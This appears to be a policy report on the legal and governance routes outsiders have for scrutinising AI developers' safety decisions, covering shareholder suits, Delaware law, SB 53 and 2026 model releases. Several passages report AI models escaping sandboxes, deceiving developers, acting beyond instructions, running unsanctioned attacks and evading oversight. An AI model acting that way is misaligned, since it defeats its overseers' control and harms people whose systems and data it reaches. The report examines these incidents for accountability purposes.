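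In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue OpenAI. Until 1964, only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The state's supreme court then extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, partly because the attorney general had practical difficulty policing charities alone. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who created the trust has such an interest, and that Musk qualified even though he had given the money through intermediaries. She left it to the jury to decide when he had learned of the alleged wrongdoing.

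The ruling helps very few outsiders. The 1964 decision was meant to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public, so someone worried about an unsafe model could not sue on that basis alone. A donor could sue, but the Foundation now has a stake worth many billions of dollars and needs few donations. Musk was an unusual representative of the public because he owns a competing AI company.

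The trial ended on 18 May 2026 after three weeks of testimony. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed the case (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*).

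Neither side can therefore cite the verdict as a judgement on how well the nonprofit oversees the business. Musk had asked for Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He got neither and said he would appeal.

The case forced OpenAI to disclose a good deal. One document from 2022 described an aim to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI's stated reason was to reduce the risk of private benefit, a legal problem for charities. The document predates the board's failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 by more than a year, so the dismissal cannot have been the only reason for the restructuring.

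### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 but had not made a final decision on when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Outsiders cannot read a confidential filing. A public prospectus would have to describe the risks and who controls the company, and might reveal more about the committee's contract.

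A listing would also let members of the public buy shares and ask questions at the company's annual meeting, but they could not choose its directors if the Foundation keeps its current rights. The agreement with California ties those rights to the Class N stock and contains no clause ending them when the company lists. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both these rights and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

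New shareholders would probably increase the pressure for revenue. The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions would then matter more, because they could cite it when investors complained about a delay. Investors might also be quicker than the public to challenge a decision that the company had wrongly labelled a safety matter, since a delay could cost them money.

### How an outsider fares under the four tests

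A researcher who suspects that OpenAI released a model despite warnings from its staff has no right to attend a meeting of the Foundation's board or its safety committee. Writing to an attorney general is more promising, as the 2025 petition showed, because the attorney general can question the company and has regular meetings where they can do so.

The attorney general might learn why OpenAI released the model, but the researcher might not, because OpenAI would owe its explanation to the state. The only regular account OpenAI has promised the public is the annual report. The Foundation's directors have better information, but most of them also sit on the company's board and may have helped make the decision they would be reviewing.

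The possible consequences are more serious than at an annual meeting. The committee can stop a release, the Foundation can replace the company's directors, and an attorney general can take OpenAI to court. But the researcher can't require any of them to act. Only voters in California and Delaware can help remove an attorney general who ignores the problem, although the mission is supposed to benefit people elsewhere too.

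## What outsiders can compel through the courts

Shareholders can sue even when a founder holds most of the votes and can defeat every shareholder proposal. They can ask a court to make a company hand over records, or to hold its directors liable, without first persuading a trustee or an attorney general to act for them. Some of these rights require owning only one share. They support Atkins's view that disputes between companies and shareholders belong in the state courts.

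A shareholder's rights depend on where the company is incorporated. Four of the six AI developers are under Delaware law. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, and xAI's parent company is incorporated in Texas.

### Inspecting a company's records

Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, any stockholder may inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Stockholders without votes have this right too, so Google employees who own only Class C shares could use it, even though they can only watch Alphabet's annual meeting.

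The stockholder sends a written demand under oath, stating the purpose and the records sought. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can go to the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes. The stockholder needs only a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2025 case in which a stockholder wanted to investigate whether Amazon had broken competition law. Delaware's Supreme Court called the test the lowest possible burden of proof in state law, and accepted pending lawsuits and investigations as evidence.

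In a case against Paramount, a judge also accepted news reports that relied on anonymous sources and were published after the shareholder's demand for records. According to *Hindsight Is 20/20* (Rosenello and Brown, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court split 3–2 in March 2026 and allowed such later evidence only in exceptional circumstances. A news report that a company had released a model over its staff's objections might not be enough to support a demand, because releasing a risky model isn't necessarily wrongdoing. The demand would be stronger if the company appeared to have broken a safety law or misled investors about its tests.

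Courts used to order some companies to produce emails. The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), which became law that March, limits stockholders mainly to inspecting nine types of formal document. The most useful for a safety question are board and committee minutes and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took. To get anything else, such as messages between safety staff and executives, a stockholder must usually show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific records are essential, which is hard to do without having seen them.

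Section 220 therefore helps stockholders investigate a safety decision mainly if the directors dealt with it. Alphabet sends its most serious launch disputes to a committee of senior executives, whose papers are not among the records Section 220 lists unless the board received them. At OpenAI, the committee that can halt a release belongs to the nonprofit parent. Section 220 covers a company's own records and some of its subsidiaries' records, so OpenAI's investors probably couldn't use it to get that committee's minutes.

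The public may not learn much even when a stockholder wins access to a company's records. The company can impose reasonable limits on how the stockholder uses and shares the records, and can black out parts unrelated to the demand. The contents may become public only if the stockholder later sues and quotes them.

Getting the records can also be slow. In *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025), a former chief executive of an events company, who was also its largest outside stockholder, demanded its records on 2 May 2025. Although the company did not defend the case, the court did not rule until 22 December, when it granted nearly everything he wanted. A large AI developer would presumably defend itself, which could take longer. Holmes and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, recommend that a company produce formal board materials but resist demands for emails.

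Companies supported the 2025 changes because some inspections had become almost as extensive as the exchange of evidence in a full lawsuit. Investor groups objected that the limits would make it harder to monitor companies, according to Croke Fairchild's *Delaware Enacts Senate Bill 21* (2025). Board papers are a reasonable place to start learning how directors supervised the business, but they are a poor substitute for emails in finding out what staff warned about before a release.

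### Suing directors for failing to oversee safety

A stockholder who finds something alarming in the records may be able to bring an oversight suit, often called a Caremark claim after a 1996 case. This is a derivative suit, so any money recovered goes to the company. Lawyers often take such cases for a fee owed only if they win or settle, so the stockholder may pay little.

The hard part is proving bad faith, since serious carelessness is not enough. A stockholder can do this mainly by showing that directors made no attempt to set up a system for learning about important risks, or that they had one and consciously ignored the information it produced. The complaint must include specific facts, but plaintiffs cannot yet use the lawsuit to obtain evidence. Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025) explains that they must rely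 on records from a section 220 demand. Delaware has therefore made oversight suits harder by narrowing what stockholders can inspect.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an example of the first kind. Three people died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries, which had to recall all its products. The company's managers allegedly knew of increasingly serious food safety problems, but there was no record that the board had ever discussed them, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that Blue Bell argued it had complied with food regulations, and the court replied that this did not mean the board had a system for monitoring food safety. The court let the case proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only food.

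The first Boeing case combined both kinds of claim. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021, the Court of Chancery allowed claims that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two crashes, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). The directors settled, and Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the roles of chair and chief executive.

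Those reforms helped the directors win the next case. After a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in January 2024, public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued. The judge from the 2021 case dismissed their claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The funds devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports the directors had received, to show that the directors had ignored warnings. The judge instead took the reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job, even though the aviation regulator later alleged 97 failures to comply with its rules.

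### How an oversight suit against an AI company might go

Suppose someone uses a newly released model to carry out a damaging cyberattack, and the developer's shares collapse. If the minutes show that directors never discussed whether the company's models could help attackers, a lawsuit against the directors would resemble the one against Blue Bell's. Anthropic could hardly deny that safety is central to its business, because it told investors so in its prospectus. Alphabet and Microsoft could more plausibly argue that AI safety is one risk among many.

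If the directors had regularly received and discussed safety reports, the case would look more like the second Boeing one, and they would probably win even if the release was a mistake. Alphabet can now point to its Risk and Compliance Committee, but that committee met once in 2025, which makes it much weaker evidence than Boeing's.

Delaware courts also distinguish between legal risk and business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they have wide freedom to decide how much business risk to take. Zurn cites a 2022 ruling that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. Where no law requires a particular safety test, skipping it may count as a business decision. New AI safety laws could therefore strengthen oversight suits, because directors who knowingly ignored them would be breaking the law.

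*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026. Recent derivative suits have mostly accused AI companies of breaking existing laws. On 11 November 2026, a shareholder sued 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers, alleging that the company trained AI on pirated works and collected people's voiceprints (Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training*, 2026). An Oklahoma pension fund had already sued Alphabet's directors over privacy. The D&O Diary describes a copyright case against Microsoft's board, and Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a similar one against Apple's board.

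None of these suits is mainly about whether a model was safe to release. Copyright and privacy cases fit the Caremark test more easily because the plaintiffs can name a law that the company allegedly broke. A derivative suit is about harm to the company, and these plaintiffs can point to costs such as damages or a fine. If a release injured the public but made a profit, stockholders might have little to sue over.

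Oversight suits rarely reach trial. An $8 billion claim by Meta's stockholders did in July 2025, perhaps the first against a public company's director to do so, according to Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. Still, the first Boeing settlement led to much bigger changes to a company's safety oversight than any shareholder vote at Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft in the 2026 season.

### Enforcing public benefit duties

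Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, only stockholders can sue the directors of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI for failing in their balancing duty, even if the directors neglect safety. The directors don't owe that duty to customers or members of the public, who can't sue over the balance however badly the company has harmed them, though they may have other legal claims. If an interest in Anthropic's purpose were enough to sue, almost anyone could.

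Section 367 also requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The $2 million threshold therefore applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, so it is worth at least that much, and $2 million is less than 0.0025% of its stock. Shareholders with $5,000 each would still need 400 people to reach the threshold.

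The rule is far stricter for unlisted companies. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at its restructuring, judging by the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, so a group of stockholders would have needed $10 billion of stock to sue. If OpenAI lists its shares, the threshold will fall to $2 million.

Section 327 of Delaware's corporation law generally requires people who bring derivative suits to have owned stock when the events in question took place, so someone who buys stock after a scandal usually cannot bring one over it. The public could not buy Anthropic's shares on an exchange until November 2026, so most small investors cannot bring such a suit over its earlier decisions.

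Stockholders who qualify to sue would still face a strong defence. The law treats directors as having met their duties to stockholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that someone of sound judgement would approve. A board that studied a model's test results and released it anyway would probably be safe, though it would be easier to challenge if it had never seen the results.

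The Court of Chancery applied this defence in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, its first ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation directors. Stockholders had challenged a financing deal at MPower Financing. According to the law firm Akerman, they lost partly because they had not inspected the company's records before suing. The case was about whether directors had to get the best deal for stockholders, so it is only an indirect guide to how a court would treat stockholders who wanted more caution.

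Public benefit corporations must report to stockholders at least every two years on how well they have served their stated benefit. The report must include the board's goals and facts about the company's progress, but the board chooses the standards for measuring that progress. Unless its own rules require it, the company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

### Texas and the 3% threshold

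A Texas law signed in May 2025 lets a company set a minimum shareholding for bringing any kind of derivative suit. The minimum can be as high as 3% of the company's shares, and plaintiffs can meet it individually or as a group. The table compares this with Delaware's rules, using a company worth $500 billion as an example.

| Legal action | Minimum holding | Cost of that holding |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware: inspecting records | One share | Price of one share |
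| Delaware: oversight suit | One share | Price of one share |
| Delaware: suit over public benefit duties at a listed company | 2% or $2 million, whichever is less | $2 million |
| Delaware: suit over public benefit duties at an unlisted company | 2% | $10 billion |
| Texas: derivative suit at a company that has adopted the highest threshold | 3% | $15 billion |

Musk moved the legal homes of Tesla and SpaceX to Texas in 2024, according to Dykema's *Corporate Law Overhaul*. Tesla set a minimum stake for shareholders bringing derivative suits within a day of the signing of the Texas law that allows one, according to *Derivative standing* on smucgi.pages.dev. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling only part of its stock, so a 3% stake is worth well over $2.25 billion. If SpaceX set its minimum at 3%, only a few very large investors could sue over a safety failure at xAI.

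A federal court upheld the Texas law in March 2026, dismissing Vladimir Gusinsky's suit against the board of Southwest Airlines for ending free checked bags. Gusinsky owned 100 shares, and Southwest had adopted a 3% ownership threshold for derivative claims before he filed (Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026)). He had brought more than 30 earlier shareholder suits, according to The Texas Lawbook.

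Companies complain about cases like his. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says Delaware companies routinely face derivative claims from small retail investors. A person with 100 shares has little to lose by suing over a baggage policy, but all shareholders bear the cost of defending the company against even a weak claim.

Critics reply that the threshold leaves small holders without a remedy. It also blocks strong claims along with weak ones. The pension funds that sued Boeing are hardly nuisance litigants, but they would probably have struggled to assemble 3% of such a large company. Delaware judges can already dismiss weak cases before the costly exchange of evidence begins, as happened with the second Boeing case. That seems a better filter than wealth, because it depends on what the directors did.

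### A lawsuit that needs no shares

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of violating a California law on unfair business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites OpenAI's July break-in at another company and other cases in which AI models acted without human control. The groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

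This suit challenges safety decisions more directly than any of the shareholder cases, and the special protections for directors don't apply because the groups are suing the companies. But private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show they lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaign groups. They are also asking a judge to halt much of an industry under a general consumer protection law. Even if the judge refuses, the groups could seek internal emails if the case survives the companies' first objections. Stockholders mostly can't get those emails under section 220 now.

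## Who made recent safety decisions, and what outsiders could learn

The public learned from a *Wall Street Journal* report on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the story later that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. The company had to weigh the model's increased persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorized behaviour.

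These reasons are fairly specific, but outsiders cannot learn from them who made the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and mentioned no board or committee. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so it may have ordered this delay, approved it or only heard about it. If the committee ordered the delay, part-time directors overruled managers on a major product. If it only heard about the delay, managers restrained themselves, and outsiders can learn little about the committee from this case.

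Reports also differed on what OpenAI had decided. Ray wrote that the company would not release the model, while Beaumont wrote that the company was delaying the release. According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, so both descriptions may be partly right.

### The Astra model that OpenAI did release

OpenAI's decision to release the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, deserves at least as much scrutiny. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. The same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped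 its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September. Demand was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. As Jackson noted, the model often seemed aware it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently elsewhere. But it also attacked targets it had described as real.

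An outsider might therefore ask why GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release when GPT-6.1 Astra was not, and whether the committee approved the first release. OpenAI has no public shareholder meeting where outsiders could ask this, and the committee does not have to explain its part in either decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. Outsiders can judge the company's later conduct against it, but OpenAI chose what to include.

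### Anthropic's delay and the rise in its share price

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced its delay himself in an essay on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. He said that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. It would use the time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, he said, which are the learned settings a thief would need to copy a model. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

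Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic itself will judge whether the progress is good enough.

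*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026), mentions no involvement by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no response from a trustee. A delay of this length may well be within a chief executive's ordinary authority. But the trust matters most when managers or investors want to press ahead, and this delay doesn't show whether the trust could stop them.

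Investors seemed pleased. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They closed 15.9% higher at $106.45. This is weak evidence against the view that investors will punish an AI company for being careful. The stock had traded for less than two weeks, and investors may have been reacting to something else, such as rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption with AI. In September, by contrast, Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

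The delay may also have been too small to worry investors. Amodei called it "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it only postponed a model that Anthropic was not yet selling. Withdrawing its best-selling model for six weeks would be a better test of investors' patience.

Neither Ortutay nor Nolan says when Anthropic made the decision. Since pretraining was due to start in November, the company may have been considering a delay while it was selling shares. If the price had fallen, investors who bought shares in the offering would have had good reason to ask what management knew at the time. The answer would also help show whether the trustees had any warning.

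Amodei also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, but Anthropic will try waiting only 14 days. The company may have a sensible reason, such as not wanting to fall behind competitors that do not wait at all. Shareholders could ask about the difference at Anthropic's first annual meeting as a listed company.

Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does this, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced into its decisions by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. Minutes showing which alternatives the directors considered could help settle the matter, but a stockholder would have to demand them and might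 have to keep them confidential.

Anthropic has let some outsiders see more. It invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. Both METR and the embedded evaluators can learn far more than a shareholder who submits a typed question. But they need the company's invitation, which is presumably why Amodei wants the law to require such access.

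### Google's weapons pledge

Google's AI Principles were public, so outsiders could see the change when the company dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. They also got a general reason for it, because two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defended the new version in a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

Shareholders had much less chance to contest the change. A shareholder proposal under Rule 14a-8 must normally reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of its previous proxy statement. Alphabet's deadline for its June 2025 meeting had passed in December 2024. A shareholder who objected in February could submit a question for the 2025 meeting, but had to wait until June 2026, 16 months after the change, for a vote on a proposal about it.

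By then, investors had turned their attention to how governments were using Google's products, and their proposal on this lost heavily. The board did not mention the change in its replies to other proposals that year, so shareholders could not tell from those replies whether the directors had approved it.

The pledge also had little legal force. ABC News recalled that the motto "Don't Be Evil", which Google featured in its 2004 prospectus, was not legally binding either. When a company breaks such a promise, critics can embarrass it and large investors can vote against its directors, but at Alphabet the founders' votes protect the directors.

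### A resignation, leaks and a request from the government

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a grave warning about AI's risks. Amodei responded with an essay saying the industry might need to slow down, according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026). The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), set out a three-step plan, and Anthropic committed to the first step, letting in embedded evaluators. None of the AI companies' annual meetings in the 2026 season produced a comparable safety commitment.

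It is hard to know how much of this was due to Coxon. Amodei said two concerns changed his mind, the first being how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer. OpenAI was also considering a slowdown at the time, after warnings from former researchers, several resignations and disclosures about AI agents escaping their sandboxes. Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei published his views more than the views themselves.

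In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with the essay that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Amodei could choose which criticisms to address, and nobody could press him on a weak answer as they might at a hearing.

Coxon continued to criticize the company from outside. On the day its shares began trading, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan presents the 14-day waiting period as partly an answer to such concerns, though it falls far short of the ban the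 protesters wanted.

A researcher who resigns to question a company's decision gives up a job and loses access to the information that made the warning worth hearing. Outsiders therefore cannot rely on someone resigning whenever a company makes a doubtful decision.

Leaks require less from the company's critics, but outsiders may find them hard to interpret. Bloomberg learned that Sam Altman had told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) noted that Amodei rejected the idea and disputed the reporting. Readers had to decide whom to believe without seeing the discussions.

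Governments can influence a release before it happens. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. No shareholder proposal discussed here sought that much control over a model. But the administration negotiates with companies on its own terms, and the public has no right to take part.

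### What disclosure laws would have revealed

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act require large developers to disclose some safety information. Developers can show that they comply with the European law by following a code of practice.

| Requirement | When it applies | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework | Yearly review; within 30 days of a material change, with reasons | The public |
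| SB 53: transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| SB 53: summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State officials; an appropriate authority in an emergency |
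| EU code: safety report on a model | When the developer puts it on the European market | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| EU code: serious incident | An initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The public would have learned little from these rules about the decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. A company must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, so outside researchers learn most about the models it considers safe enough to sell. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not trigger a report, and neither did postponing a training run. California may have received information about Astra's risks inside OpenAI through the regular summaries, but those are confidential.

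SB 53's rule on changes to safety frameworks is more promising. A covered company that materially weakens its framework for catastrophic risks must publish the new version and give its reasons. Shareholders might want a similar explanation from a board, and under this rule they can get one without winning a vote. The rule would probably not have applied to Google's pledge even if it had been in force in February 2025, because a framework for catastrophic risks need not include a pledge about weapons and surveillance.

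In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It overlaps with the company's older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and includes practices beyond what the law requires. An outsider who thinks OpenAI has broken one of its own rules therefore has to check which document contains that rule. California can penalize a company for violating the framework that SB 53 requires, but a promise made only in the older document may be harder to enforce.

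Incident notices also have gaps, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk that materializes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception significantly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A serious break-in by an AI agent might therefore not require a notice.

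The people affected may not hear about an incident promptly either. Jackson reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian government medical data, and that the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. A notice to California would not necessarily have reached Australia. OpenAI did publish a report in September, which told the public more than a confidential notice would have. It covered six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, in which models had acted without authorization, coordinated with each other or evaded oversight.

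Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and generally pass the reports to directors every quarter. These reports could help a board learn what managers have left out. Outsiders learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from newspapers, but the law doesn't extend the same protection to someone who goes to one.

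### Independent grades for governance

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer AI, ranks AI companies twice a year. For its summer 2026 AI Safety Index, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six domains. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the domains. The industry as a whole failed on existential safety, meaning protection against threats to humanity's survival. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) also contrasted Anthropic's rank with the industry's failure.

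Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), apparently about the same index, reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Krishan noted that companies, including Google, had reversed bans on military use. Grading can therefore draw attention to changes that companies would rather not discuss.

A high rank is weak evidence that outsiders can question the company. The panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its AI and a missile strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know how the system had been used. He added that such a use would not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

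This answer points to a limit on every forum, because a trustee or shareholder cannot learn how a customer used a model by asking the chief executive if he does not know. Investors had raised the same problem with Alphabet over its government customers. Companies would need to collect information on how customers use their models before they could account for that use.

A narrower assessment, *OpenAI Report Card*, examined OpenAI one year after its agreement with the attorneys general. It concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because the two boards still overlapped almost entirely. It also suggested that Paul Christiano's appointment was a public relations move. He was appointed on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for such an appointment.

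The paper starts from the view that OpenAI was never likely to put its mission before profit, so its harsh judgement is unsurprising. Outsiders can verify how many directors sit on both boards more easily than why someone was appointed. Christiano may be useful even if the timing of his appointment suited OpenAI. A better test would be whether he has ever voted to delay a model, but outsiders cannot see his votes.

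### The case for keeping decisions confidential

Companies have some good reasons not to explain every safety decision in public. A detailed account of how a model failed a test could help criminals exploit the weakness. Staff may be less willing to record doubts, and directors less willing to change their minds, if they expect their words to become public. Inviting objections before each decision could also delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a related argument for company discretion at a meeting hosted by King Charles in September. He said companies should hold back an unsafe product and "keep engineering", as they always had.

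The security argument is strongest for technical details. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings on weaknesses in cryptography, which protects private messages and payments. Publishing the full findings could have helped attackers, but the companies could still tell the public that they had found weaknesses. Jain likewise described GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour without explaining how to reproduce it, and Amodei's September essay links to a redacted risk report. These examples give no reason to think that naming the person or committee that shelved a model would endanger anyone.

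Secrecy can also make people less safe. If OpenAI waited weeks to tell Australian officials about the medical data, the officials lost time they could have used to look for other damage and protect their systems. The affected organization usually needs the details of such an incident quickly, even when the public should not learn them.

Protecting candour is a better reason to keep some discussions private. A committee member who worries about a model should be able to say so before having enough evidence to defend that concern in public. But a company can report the outcome without publishing the discussion. Zico Kolter disclosed outcomes in this way when he testified about the safety committee's requests for delays. Publishing individual votes would be riskier, since directors might find it harder to compromise.

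A company can be justified in making an urgent decision before consulting outsiders, but it should still explain the decision afterwards. OpenAI gave reasons on the same day as The Wall Street Journal's story. It could also have said, in one more sentence, whether the committee had ordered the delay, without revealing anything about how to misuse the model.
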